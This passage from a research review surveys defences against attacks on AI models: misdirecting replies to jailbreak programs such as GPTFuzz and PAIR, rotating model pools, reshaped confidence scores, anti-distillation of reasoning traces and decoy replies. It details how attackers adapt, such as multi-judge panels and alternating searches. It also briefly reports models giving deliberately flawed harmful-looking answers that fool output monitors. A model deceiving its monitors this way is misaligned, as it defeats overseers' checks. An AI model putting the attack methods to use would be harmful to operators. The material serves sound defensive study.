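A better test is to run real attack programs against a defended model. Soosahabi and Namsani did this with programs including GPTFuzz and PAIR, giving each 50 goals and up to 50 rounds per goal. The targets were Vicuna 13B, a chatbot model from 2023, and an 8-billion-parameter model modified to rarely refuse. Llama Guard 3 was the detector. Whenever a program reported success, the researchers read the final answer and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a second opinion.

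| Program and target | Blocking: reported successes | Blocking: verified | Misdirection: reported successes | Misdirection: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, modified model | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR, modified model | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |

Over these 200 runs with each defence, verified successes fell from 30 under blocking to 1 under misdirection, while reported successes almost tripled, from 65 to 186. Misdirecting replies accounted for 176 of the 186. Fewer than half of the successes reported under blocking were real, even against a target that hardly ever refuses. The worst case, which implies that all of them are real, is therefore far from practice.

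Verified successes fell partly because misdirection ended the attacks early, since the programs stop at the first reply that their judge accepts. GPTFuzz averaged 34 to 38 rounds per goal under blocking but only 6 or 7 under misdirection, and PAIR's average fell from more than 40 to between 16 and 20. If real successes had come at the same rate per round as under blocking, the shortened runs would have produced about eight.

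The runs produced one, which is fewer than early stopping alone would explain. The false successes may have misdirected the programs, as Soosahabi and Namsani suggest, or later rounds may be more productive than early ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also leaves out an obvious response, since an attacker could check each reported success, reject the false ones and let the program continue. GPTFuzz had more than 40 unused rounds for each goal on average, so a few checks per goal would have allowed several more searches within the same limit.

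The choice of models also limits the results. Both targets were small open models, one of them three years old, and the attack programs used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write their prompts. A current commercial model would probably give harmful answers to fewer of the prompts, but a current attacker would also have a better model for writing prompts and a better judge. The experiments do not show which of these changes would matter more.

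### Attackers who expect misdirection

An adaptive attacker's easiest countermeasure is to warn the judge. In an appendix, Soosahabi and Namsani repeated the PAIR attack on Vicuna and this time told the judge that the target might return cooperative but useless replies, which should get low scores. After an apparent success, the program also sent the same prompt three times and required two of the replies to pass.

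The warning had less effect than one might expect. The program still reported 37 successes under misdirection, of which 35 were misdirecting replies and two were real. Under blocking, the warned judge produced five verified successes out of 50, the same number as the original judge. The difference between five and two is too small to establish that misdirection still helped. If both defences were equally good, seven successes would split at least this unevenly by chance more than 40 per cent of the time. Better evidence that misdirection still helped is that the judge accepted 35 misdirecting replies despite the warning.

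Combining several judges worked much better for the attacker. The researchers gave each reply to all six judges and varied how many had to accept it and what score they had to give. The most lenient rule required three judges to score a reply above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this rule, misdirection fooled the panel 71 per cent of the time, and the panel missed 3 per cent of harmful answers. The strictest rule required four judges to give a score above 0.9, which reduced the fooling rate to 8 per cent but raised the miss rate to 18 per cent.

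In Soosahabi and Namsani's model, a stricter panel helps the attacker, although they present it as a trade-off that restrains the attacker because it discards more real successes. After missing a real success, the attacker only has to make more attempts, which is easy, while a false success uses up a scarce human check. If the detector misses 5 per cent of harmful answers, the strictest panel raises the ceiling from 7 to 35 per cent with one check, and from 29 to 88 per cent with five. If the detector misses only 1 per cent, the ceiling for the same attacker is 9 per cent with one check and 39 per cent with five.

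Panels may do less well outside this test, whose harmful answers were chosen for being easy to recognise. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 from Soosahabi and Namsani's six, with 6,642 human labels on replies to real attacks. The judges' accuracy was close to chance. Averaging their scores did not help much, and on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. People labelled only replies that another judge had already called harmful, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary replies. An attacker faces much the same selection, however, because the replies worth checking are those that a judge has accepted as harmful.

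Misdirection can also be subtler than a passage of shuffled words. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains deliberate errors. These answers fooled every output-only monitor the researchers tested. Probes that read the model's internal activations detected them reliably, but an attacker with only query access cannot use such probes. This makes it more plausible that judges will remain easy to fool as models improve. It does not show that a fixed recipe for misdirection would still work against an attacker who had collected examples of it and trained a judge to spot them.

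### Shared mistakes and unequal requests

The formulas assume that the detector and the attacker's judge miss harmful answers independently of each other. Soosahabi and Namsani defend this by arguing that the attacker cannot influence the detector's decision. That doesn't establish independence, because two models can make the same mistakes without either influencing the other, for instance if they learned from similar data.

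In one extreme case among the calculated pairings, Llama Guard 3 is both the detector and the attacker's judge. Its average miss rate of 7 per cent would imply that an attacker facing blocking has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, but the researchers calculated the bound separately for each request and got 0.1 per cent. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same answer will, as the attacker's judge, reject exactly the harmful answers it missed as the detector.

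Different models also share mistakes, though less completely. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from judging jailbreaks, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two different kinds of automated judge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that models which share an error may not contradict each other, so an attacker who compares judges cannot always find the error.

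Shared mistakes usually help the operator in this setting, because the attacker's judge also misses answers that got past the detector. If the judge in the worked example misses 60 per cent of those answers instead of 10, the attacker's chance of success after 100 attempts falls from 99 to 87 per cent under blocking, and the misdirection ceiling falls from 9 to 4 per cent. The attacker can reduce this advantage by choosing a judge unlike the operator's detector.

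The worked example also gives every request the same chance of success. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts to jailbreak leading models with 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as in the blocking formula. Averaged over all prompts, that probability shrinks much more slowly, because a few prompts have a tiny chance of working on any attempt. Suppose half of an attacker's requests had an 8.9 per cent chance per attempt and the other half 0.1 per cent, for an average of 4.5 per cent. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker would have succeeded on 55 per cent of the requests, compared with 99 per cent if every request had a 4.5 per cent chance. Blocking therefore delays the attacker longer on some requests than in the simple example,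 but repeated attempts will eventually succeed on any request whose chance is above zero.

### When the attacker can check cheaply

The most important assumption behind the ceiling is how much effort verification takes. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that misdirection may not work in ordinary software security, where an attacker can use a program to test whether an attack has produced, say, a working key. A false key fails at once, so the attacker can check every apparent success and the verification budget is in effect unlimited.

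The same is true of many attacks on AI systems. Someone who wants a chatbot to write malicious code can test the code on an isolated computer. Someone who tricks an AI agent into sending them a file can see whether it arrives, and someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an image filter can see whether the site publishes it. Misdirection offers little protection in such cases, and the blocking formula applies again. Misdirection works best when the attacker wants written instructions that only an expert or a long experiment could verify.

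Such answers are also the hardest for honest users to check. Soosahabi and Namsani expect misdirecting replies to do these users little harm because only flagged requests receive them, but they did not test this, and they accept that a chatbot may still need to give clear refusals. If attacks are rare, most flagged requests can be legitimate, as in the earlier example where 91 per cent were. A chemist flagged by mistake would get a friendly, plausible but useless answer, with no sign that anything was wrong. The same problem came up again in the 2026 dispute over hidden safeguards.

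## Experiments with rotating pools of models

A rotating pool changes which model answers rather than changing the answer, so that an attack prepared against one model reaches a different one. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built several such pools, mostly for small image classifiers and malware detectors. The designs differ in where the extra models come from, how the system chooses among them, and whether it replaces them.

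### A random choice for every request

The simplest design, used in *MTDeep*, keeps a fixed pool and picks one model at random for each input. The operator has to train and store every model in advance, but only one runs for each input, so the defence adds almost no delay. However, because the pool stays the same, an attacker has time to look for a change to the input that fools every model in it.

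*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) applies random choice of models to malware detection and focuses on how to pick the pool. The input to a malware detector is usually a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the program has some feature, such as a permission or a call to a system function. An attacker therefore has to add or remove whole features while keeping the malware working, and can't change a value slightly as with a pixel. Adding features is fairly easy, because they can be put in code that never runs, but removing them is more likely to break the malware.

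Rashid and Such start with four ordinary malware detectors and many hardened versions of them. They expose each candidate to simulated attacks of increasing intensity and score it. The score rises with accuracy and two related measures, and falls with false positives and missed malware. They then keep either the five best candidates at each intensity or the best one from each family of models, such as decision trees or neural networks. The second method gives up some quality for variety. They hope this will make attacks transfer less easily between models.

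Finally, the system needs a probability of using each model. It can get these by solving a game like the one in *MTDeep* or by ranking the models. Under ranking, the best of five models gets a weight of 5 and the worst a weight of 1, so the system uses the best for a third of all requests and the worst for a fifteenth. If the operator expects no attacks, both methods always use the most accurate model. If there is no information about the threat, StratDef assumes the strongest attacker.

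Rashid and Such tested StratDef on 11,120 Android apps and 39,392 Windows programs. Most of their attackers had the defender's training data but did not know which models were in the pool, so they attacked substitute models they had trained themselves. Rashid and Such report that StratDef increased accuracy by more than 50 per cent on both platforms under the most adverse conditions.

Half the programs in each test were malware, which makes false positives look less serious than they are. The original Android collection contained 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 harmful ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless apps would lose only 2.5 points of accuracy in the balanced test, but on the full collection it would raise about 6,200 false alarms, more than the number of harmful apps.

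### New models in every car

A car manufacturer typically installs the same road-sign classifier in every car and leaves it unchanged until the next software update. An attacker can buy one car, extract the classifier, and design stickers that make every car of that model misread a sign. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, proposed that each car should train its own models after leaving the factory. Their system, fMTD, works as follows:

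1. The car's computer copies the factory model and adds a random number to each parameter.
2. It retrains the copy on the original training images until the accuracy on a separate set of images stops improving.
3. It repeats these steps until it has, say, 20 different "fork models".
4. All the forks classify each new image. If they disagree by more than a set amount, the system treats the image as an attack.
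5. The most common label becomes the answer. If a driver is available, the system can instead ask the driver about any image it has flagged.

The design relies on forks making different mistakes. In preliminary tests, alterations that always fooled the original model fooled a newly trained one only 7 per cent of the time on digits and road signs, and 17 per cent on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers then showed attacked images to 20 new models at once. The models disagreed about 51 per cent of the images, which would have raised an alarm. When they all agreed, they were correct 99.5 per cent of the time.

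With 20 forks and no driver, voting produced the right label for up to 98 per cent of attacked photographs and road signs. Accuracy on ordinary road signs stayed at about 97 per cent, the same as for the factory model. At its most sensitive setting, the alarm goes off if even one fork's label differs, and it flagged more than 20 per cent of ordinary photographs. For road signs, a setting that flagged 4 per cent of ordinary images brought the defence's success rate close to 100 per cent, but the driver would have to identify one ordinary sign in every 25. Song and colleagues assume that the driver never makes a mistake.

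Training 20 forks for road signs took about 45 minutes on a small computer board designed for vehicles and robots, so an electric car could do it while charging overnight. In one example of the forks in use, the camera takes 167 milliseconds to collect 20 images and the forks take another 86 to classify them. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers seven metres in that time.

To reduce the delay, the system can start with three forks and add others only while the votes remain too divided. It then uses three or four forks on average for an ordinary image, and up to 13 for an attacked one. An attacker can therefore make the defence take more time and energy. On the larger of two boards used to test a later version, an ordinary image took 1.4 milliseconds at 4.8 watts and an attacked one took 2.4 milliseconds at 10.8 watts, which is nearly four times the energy.

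### Attackers who copy the procedure

*DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021) added two attackers who design their images to defeat fMTD itself, which the 2019 paper did not test. The stronger attacker has the factory model and the training data, makes 20 forks by following the published procedure, and looks for an alteration that fools as many of them as possible.

| Images | Success against the attacker's own 20 forks | Success against one unseen model |
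|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50% | 38% |
| Photographs | 57% | 52% |
| Road signs | 52% | 51% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because only the results for the attacker's own pool depend on winning a vote. Even so, on road signs the attack worked almost as well without access to the car's actual models. The earlier attack, designed against the factory model alone, had fooled a new model only 7 per cent of the time.

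With false alarms on about 2 per cent of ordinary road signs and a driver resolving every alarm, the complete system's success rate also fell, from 98.9 to 72 per cent. At the most sensitive setting, the forks flagged 94 of 100 attacked signs and labelled only one of the other six correctly.

The weaker attacker has only the training data and designs a single alteration to use on many images. This alteration fooled the factory model 38 per cent of the time and a new model 37 per cent, so replacing the model had hardly any effect. The full system, with a driver, stopped 95 per cent of these attacks but also flagged 11 per cent of ordinary signs.

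Forks share this weakness because they all come from one factory model. Training each new model from scratch removed most of it, and the defence then stopped 99 per cent of the stronger attacks on road signs, with 4 per cent false alarms. Training from scratch took up to four times as many passes through the data, but less than twice as many for road signs. At that ratio, training 20 models would take about 80 minutes instead of 45, which seems worthwhile for such an improvement.

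There are two reasons for caution. Song and colleagues point out that real factory models are larger, and that engineers may have tuned them by hand in ways that training from scratch would lose. The attacks also all seem to have been designed against forks. An attacker who knew that the car trained its models from scratch could train similar models, design attacks against those, and might then succeed more often.

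### A new pool after a thousand queries

*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) protects an online classifier that anyone can query. It makes ten "student" models by adding random noise to the parameters of one base model, and retrains each student on its own set of shifted or rotated images. It then uses adversarial training to harden five of the ten students when the task is classifying digits, and eight or nine when it is classifying photographs. Every image goes to all ten students, and the service returns the most confident student's answer.

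Amich and Eshete harden only part of the pool because adversarial training makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. They expect the unhardened students to be more confident about ordinary images and the hardened ones about attacked images. Mixing the two kinds also makes the pool more varied. In pools of four, attacks transferred least when two or three students were hardened, and more when all four were.

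Choosing the most confident student is deterministic, so a given pool always returns the same answer for the same image. The answer can change only when a new pool takes over, which happens once the query budget (1,000 in the experiments) runs out.

A year later, *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) added a check for unusual inputs and tested both versions against a further attack. The table gives accuracy on photographs when nine of the ten students were hardened. The fast gradient sign method changes all pixels in one step, and projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. These three attacks used a model's parameters, while SPSA used only the model's answers to queries.

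| Attack | Undefended | Single hardened model | Morphence | Morphence-2.0, tolerant check | Morphence-2.0, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 75% | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| Fast gradient sign | 20% | 37% | 39% | 47% | 47% |
| Projected gradient descent | 10% | 14% | 10% | 28% | 52% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 1% | 41% | 45% | 45% |
| SPSA | 39% | 59% | 63% | 70% | 75% |

Morphence's clearest advantage over a single hardened model is that it keeps its accuracy on ordinary images. Its large gain against the Carlini–Wagner attack is misleading, because the attacker had the parameters of the base model but not those of the students, so the test measured how well the attack transferred from the base model to the students. The single hardened model scored 1 per cent, which suggests that the attacker targeted it directly. Even a pool of four students with no adversarial training scored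 about 42 per cent, so changing the model slightly was enough to defeat many of these attacks.

SPSA is a fairer test because the attacker queried Morphence itself. Under SPSA, the pool's accuracy on photographs was only four points higher than the single hardened model's, while on digits it was 98 per cent, compared with 59 for the hardened model. Amich and Eshete also extracted a copy of the service and attacked the copy. The pool's advantage was then less than two points on both photographs and digits.

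To isolate the effect of replacing the pool, Amich and Eshete also used SPSA to find images that fooled the first pool, then sent them to the next four. Of these images, 87 per cent of the digits stopped working but only 21 per cent of the photographs did, so an attacker could reuse about four out of five successful photographs after the whole pool had changed. As with forks, every student in every pool came from the same base model.

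### How fast can an operator replace a pool?

Frequently replacing the pool means training many models. Amich and Eshete used five pools of ten models for their 5,000 test images, which is one model for every 100 images. They prepared all the models in advance and did not measure how long this took. Running ten student models on every query also requires about ten times the computation of running a single model.

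They do give a formula for the smallest practical query budget. If training a pool takes *T* seconds, answering a query takes *t* seconds, and *K* pools are in reserve, the budget must be at least *T* / (*K* × *t*). With a smaller budget, the service could run out of pools before the next one is ready.

If training takes 45 minutes, as it did for the 20 forks, and each answer takes 5 milliseconds, then with five pools in reserve the budget has to be at least 108,000 queries, over a hundred times the number used in the experiments. At that budget, a service that is always busy would use up a pool every nine minutes but finish a new one only every 45, so the reserve would shrink to one pool and the budget would have to rise to 540,000. An attacker could cause this by flooding the service with queries, unless the operator had enough machines to train several pools at once.

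According to NIST, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so an attacker could complete many of them before even the experimental budget ran out. Other customers' queries would also count towards the budget, so an attacker who sent a tenth of the traffic would get only 100 queries to each pool. But if four out of five successful images still work after a change of pool, much of what the attacker learned from those 100 queries is probably still useful too.

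### Sending unusual images to hardened models

Morphence did poorly against projected gradient descent because almost all the attacked photographs went to unhardened students, which gave wrong labels with high confidence. Morphence selected among the students by their confidence, and an attack can raise a model's confidence in the wrong label.

Morphence-2.0 therefore checks each image before choosing a student. A separate model measures how far the image's features are from those of the training images. If the distance is above a threshold, the most confident hardened student classifies the image. Otherwise, the most confident unhardened student does. The tolerant check sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of a sample of ordinary images fall below it. For the strict check, the figure is 90 per cent.

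On digits, the tolerant and strict checks both sorted every image correctly in tests of two of the attacks. On photographs, the tolerant check sent 92 per cent of ordinary images to the unhardened group but caught only 44 per cent of the images altered by projected gradient descent. The strict check caught all of the altered images but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by almost four points.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 photographs are attacks using projected gradient descent. Switching from the tolerant check to the strict one would correct about 24 more attacked images but cause about 3,900 more mistakes on ordinary ones. The tolerant check is much easier to justify, since it improved accuracy under all four attacks and lowered accuracy for honest users by only 0.3 points compared with the undefended model.

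With nine of the ten students hardened, only one model handles ordinary images. Most customers, and any attacker whose images pass the check, therefore query the same model until the pool expires.

### Schedules, triggers and models that never come back

All of these designs change without any sign of an attack, and some also respond to suspicious inputs.

| Design | Change without any sign of attack | Change for a suspicious input |
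|---|---|---|
| MTDeep, StratDef | Random choice for each input | None |
| fMTD, DeepMTD | New forks when the computer is idle | More forks vote, or the driver decides |
| Morphence | New pool when the query budget runs out | None |
| Morphence-2.0 | New pool when the query budget runs out | A hardened student answers |

A query budget is a trigger, but it works like a schedule that counts queries instead of hours. Amich and Eshete also considered refusing to answer suspicious users, but decided against it because a user's queries alone rarely show who is an attacker, and mistakes would deny service to legitimate customers. Morphence-2.0 does act on suspicion, but it still answers, and a mistake affects only one image. Restoration is automatic, because the next ordinary-looking image goes back to the unhardened group.

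The operator discards each pool when it expires and never restores it. This means the operator doesn't have to judge whether the attack is over, which is the hardest part of any restoration rule. It also means an attacker gains nothing by waiting for the old models to return.

Rotation works only while the operator can keep producing replacements as good as the models they replace. fMTD puts a new fork into service only if its accuracy meets a set requirement, and Morphence remakes a student model with less noise if it has lost too much accuracy. These checks measure average accuracy, but two models with the same average can make different mistakes. In Song and colleagues' tests, at least one of 20 forks disagreed with the others on more than a fifth of ordinary photographs. Voting hides much of this disagreement, but a service that relies on one model at a time would change some honest users'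 answers with every replacement.

The defence also makes safety testing harder, because a manufacturer can thoroughly test one factory model but not the different models that each car trains overnight. After an accident, investigators would need the exact models that were running at the time, so the car would have to keep copies of models that the defence is supposed to discard.

Ryan and colleagues' literature search showed that producing replacement models has remained rare. The method suits networks that a small computer can retrain in a few minutes each, but a large language model takes far more computation to retrain. FlexLLM avoids retraining by rotating a model's settings and prompts instead of the model itself.

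### The attackers that designers chose

Most of these experiments tested an attack prepared on one model and used against another. This is a realistic test for stickers on road signs, because the attacker has to design the sticker in advance and cannot see how a passing car classifies the sign. It is much less realistic for an online service, where an attacker can query the pool itself and adjust the attack based on its outputs.

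The size of the alterations also affects how often attacks transfer between models. Song and colleagues mostly used the weakest setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary between two labels. Such an image may cross back if the boundary moves slightly. When they allowed larger changes, the attacks transferred more often, but the changes were also easier for people to notice.

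Amich and colleagues, by contrast, let their attacks change each pixel by up to 0.3. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is nearly a third of the range and about ten times what researchers commonly allow on such photographs. The large changes partly explain the low accuracy of every model in the table, and they probably also made attacked images easier for Morphence-2.0 to recognise as unusual. None of the attacks was designed to evade this check, and Tramèr's proof gives reason to doubt that the check would do as well against one that was.

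The SPSA experiment may not have tested Morphence's query budget at all. SPSA sends many queries for each image it alters, but the five pools shared a total budget of 5,000 queries, exactly the number of test images, so the queries sent while altering an image seem not to have counted. In a real service they would count, and the pool might change several times during one attack, which could make Morphence more effective than it was in the published results.

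Other errors favoured the defence, and the designers found two of the largest themselves by testing against a different attacker. Morphence appeared to beat adversarial training on photographs until its designers also tested it against projected gradient descent, and fMTD's success rate on road signs fell by 27 percentage points when the attacker copied its procedure. Independent researchers later looked for attacks that would defeat these designs.

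## Experiments that alter the answers a suspected attacker receives

Keeping one model and changing its output takes fewer resources than maintaining a rotating pool of models. Researchers have tried this against attackers who read confidence scores, want to copy the model, or want answers it should refuse to give. Some of these defences alter answers only when an attack is suspected, while others alter every answer, including those given to honest users.

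### Confidence scores that point the wrong way

An image classifier gives each label a raw score and picks the label with the highest. The margin is the original label's score minus the highest other score, and the classifier's answer changes when the margin falls below zero. A query attack with access to the scores tries small changes to the image and keeps those that shrink the margin.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the label unchanged but alters the scores so that the margin appears to grow when it is shrinking. The simpler of its two versions divides margins into bands six units wide and reflects each margin about the middle of its band. The middle of the lowest band is 3, so a true margin of 5 appears as 1. If an attacker starts at 5 and finds a change that reduces the true margin to 4, the displayed margin rises from 1 to 2, and the attacker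 discards a useful change. A change that increases the true margin to 5.5 lowers the displayed margin to 0.5, so the attacker keeps it.

Chen and colleagues tested this version against the Square attack, which alters random square patches of an image, using 2,500 queries per image. They compared it with adversarial training, using both small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger ones (ImageNet).

| Defence | Small photographs: ordinary | Small photographs: attacked | Larger photographs: ordinary | Larger photographs: attacked |
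|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.1% | 77.1% | 9.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 67.4% | 66.3% | 51.1% |
| Reshaped scores | 94.8% | 80.6% | 77.2% | 62.5% |

The defence adds about 0.15 milliseconds per small photograph and needs no retraining. It does nothing against an attacker who uses only the labels, or one who prepares images on a substitute model, because it does not change the labels.

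Everyone gets reshaped scores all the time, so there is no trigger to produce false positives and no normal service to restore. To limit the harm, Chen and colleagues also adjust the reported confidence to better match how often the model is right. On small photographs, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Individual scores can still mislead, because reflection reverses the order of margins within a band. A website that sends its least certain pictures to human moderators could therefore send some of the wrong ones.

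An attacker who guesses how the defence works can keep the changes that seem to make the attack less successful. In Chen and colleagues' own test, this reduced accuracy on small photographs from 81 to 57 per cent with 100 queries per image. Their second version therefore adds a smooth wave to the margin, so that the displayed value rises in some places and falls in others. Accuracy then stayed above 76 per cent whether the attacker searched in the opposite direction or in both directions.

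*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes an attack that gets around the wave. The attacker looks for lower margins until progress stops, then for higher ones until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. Against one ImageNet model, this reduced accuracy from 61.7 to 41.5 per cent with the wave and from 79.9 to 17.5 per cent with the reflection.

Fu and colleagues were promoting a rival design, which tries to mislead searches in both directions. In its randomised form, each true margin has two possible displayed values. With their settings, a true margin of 5 appears as 5.3 or 0.3, a margin of 4 as 4.6 or 0.6, and a margin of 1 as 2.5 or 1.5. An attacker who moves from 5 to 4 and sees 0.6 is stuck, because moving on to 1 would raise the displayed margin to 1.5 or 2.5 and look like a step backwards.

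On the same model, this design kept 78 per cent accuracy under the alternating attack and 66 per cent under the most damaging tactic, which occasionally accepts a change that looks worse. But that tactic is weak even against the undefended model, which kept 61.5 per cent accuracy under it and only 3.1 per cent under the ordinary attack. A better adaptive attack may well exist.

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the ordinary attack's chance of success, even with unlimited queries. That chance is at most 1 in 2,048 if the margin starts at 6 or more and no single change moves it by more than 0.5. In the experiment, the ordinary attack succeeded on about 24 per cent of images. Many images must therefore have started with smaller margins, or single changes must have moved the margin much further.

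### Wrong labels for would-be copiers

Someone extracting an image classifier must send it many pictures, and seldom has pictures like those the operator trained it on. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes a defence that exploits this. A detector measures how unusual each input is. For familiar inputs, the service returns the normal model's prediction. As inputs become more unusual, it shifts gradually to the predictions of a second model designed to be wrong. The attacker therefore receives false labels for most pictures, and a copy trained on those labels is less accurate.

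Orekondy and colleagues' prediction poisoning changes the model's predictions by an adjustable amount to push the training of an attacker's copy of the model in the wrong direction. *Isolation and Induction* (2023), a later paper on model extraction, notes that this protection reduces accuracy for honest users. Another early defence changed the scores but kept the top label, and it failed against attackers who trained their copies on labels alone.

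Adaptive misinformation decides separately for each request whether to alter the answer, so a customer who sends an unusual picture still gets a normal answer to the next one that resembles the training data. Its false positives affect honest users with unusual inputs, who may most need a warning. If a clinic buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different from the training data, the service could return wrong diagnoses for image after image without any sign of a problem. If the service refused instead, the clinic would at least know to have a doctor look.

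### Reasoning that teaches badly

The most useful material for copying a language model is often its reasoning trace, the working it writes out before the final answer. A rival collects traces from the operator's model, the teacher, and trains a student model on them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, alter the teacher's choice of words so that the traces still lead to right answers but make poor training material. The method has four steps:

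1. The operator chooses a small model, the proxy, to stand in for the rival's unknown student.
2. The operator calculates which small adjustment to the proxy's parameters would make it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics, and saves a second copy with that adjustment.
3. As the teacher writes, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
4. The teacher becomes more likely to choose tokens that the worsened copy favours more than the original does.

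Training a student on a token shifts its parameters to make that token more likely. For small changes the relationship is symmetrical, so if making the proxy worse makes a token more likely, training the proxy on that token makes it worse. The operator can therefore score every candidate token by running two copies of a small model instead of simulating a training step for each, which saves a great deal of computation.

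If the teacher would normally choose token *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the new probability is proportional to *p*(*x*) × e^(λΔ(*x*)). Here Δ(*x*) measures how much more the worsened copy favours the token, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and λΔ is −0.3 for the first and +0.3 for the second. The probabilities become 45 and 55 per cent, so the teacher is now more likely to choose the second token than the first.

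Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student, and a proxy from a different model family than the student. They compared their method, antidistillation sampling, with raising the temperature, which makes all of the teacher's choices more random. Raising the temperature pushed the student's accuracy below its level before copying only when it reduced the teacher's own accuracy to 20 per cent. Antidistillation sampling could do the same to the student while the teacher still scored 70 per cent.

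Output quality falls more for honest users than these scores indicate. Savani and colleagues published sample traces from different settings. At a setting where the teacher scored 82 per cent, the trace is readable apart from a few oddities. At 71 per cent, close to the setting that ruined the student's performance, the trace repeats the word "fiber" and wrongly tells the user that the model cannot help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. At 28 per cent, the text is mostly fragments in several languages. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also reports correct answers with incoherent reasoning, and concludes that measuring the teacher's accuracy is not enough.

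Garbled text also helps the copier. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that an attacker can discard strange-looking traces, request new ones, or have a small model flag them. Their method deletes some of the most influential sentences from the finished trace, starting with those that plan, check or express doubt. It leaves the final answer unchanged and needs no proxy student.

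The deletion works only if student models learn to rely on the same sentences as their teacher. In a preliminary test, the overlap between the teacher's and student's five most influential sentences rose modestly after copying, from 0.33 to 0.41 on one set of problems and from 0.23 to 0.31 on another (1 would be a perfect match). Hartman and colleagues nevertheless report that the deletions consistently weakened students from several model families. They delete sentences whose content they consider redundant, but someone learning mathematics from the working may want to see why the model changed its approach.

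Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, have a second language model rewrite each finished trace. The rewrite must keep the answer correct and the text coherent. Another model proposes instructions for the rewriter, and the researchers score each instruction by how much it harms a set of proxy students. The best instruction reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The harm was greater for stronger students, which is encouraging for an operator worried mainly about capable rivals.

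All these designs face the objection that a serious copier will keep training the student after copying. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by having the student attempt many problems after copying and learn from which answers were correct. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its normal level. All three made the student worse immediately after copying. After the further training, the students from the 10 and 30 per cent settings were almost as good as one that had copied clean traces, and better than one that had skipped copying.

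Their other experiments suggest why. Copying increased the share of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and the further training turned occasional successes into reliable ones. The student therefore only needs to learn enough from the altered traces to get an occasional right answer. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but mainly because it made the teacher so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent loss would be too much for a commercial service.

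The student in this test had only half a billion parameters, and the tasks were all mathematical. The damage might be harder to undo on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically, such as writing essays or giving legal advice. Javaheri and colleagues also did not test trace rewriting or sentence deletion, but they expect defences that depend on subtle patterns in the text to fail once an attacker rephrases it. The high figure for trace rewriting comes from tests immediately after copying, so it is weak evidence of lasting protection.

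As tested, antidistillation methods alter traces for every user. An operator could restrict them to suspected accounts, but would then need a rule for returning an account to normal traces, and none of these papers provides one. It is also difficult to tell from a single request whether a user is copying the model. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher and a copier might request in the same words. They recommend looking for patterns across many related requests, although copiers make this harder by using many accounts.

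Hartman and colleagues mention LADS, which addresses copying through multiple accounts without accusing anyone. It links the random choices used to answer similar prompts from different accounts, while each user sees nothing unusual. Someone copying the model should then get less new material from extra accounts.

### Decoys in place of refusals

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, try to end jailbreak attacks by making them appear to succeed. Their system, ProAct, acts only after the protected model has refused a request. One model recognises the refusal and summarises the subject of the request in a few words. A second model writes a harmless decoy from the summary alone, which reduces the risk that it will answer the original request. A third judges whether the decoy looks like the result of a successful jailbreak and, if not, explains what is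 wrong so that the second can try again.

Many decoys consist of a confident introduction and a string of emoji or code that supposedly contains the instructions but has nothing useful in it. Soosahabi and Namsani's replies serve the same purpose in ordinary prose.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four attack programs and four collections of harmful requests. PAIR, TAP and DAGR search for a single prompt that works, while X-Teaming plans a whole conversation. The published success rates, averaged over all models and collections, are as follows.

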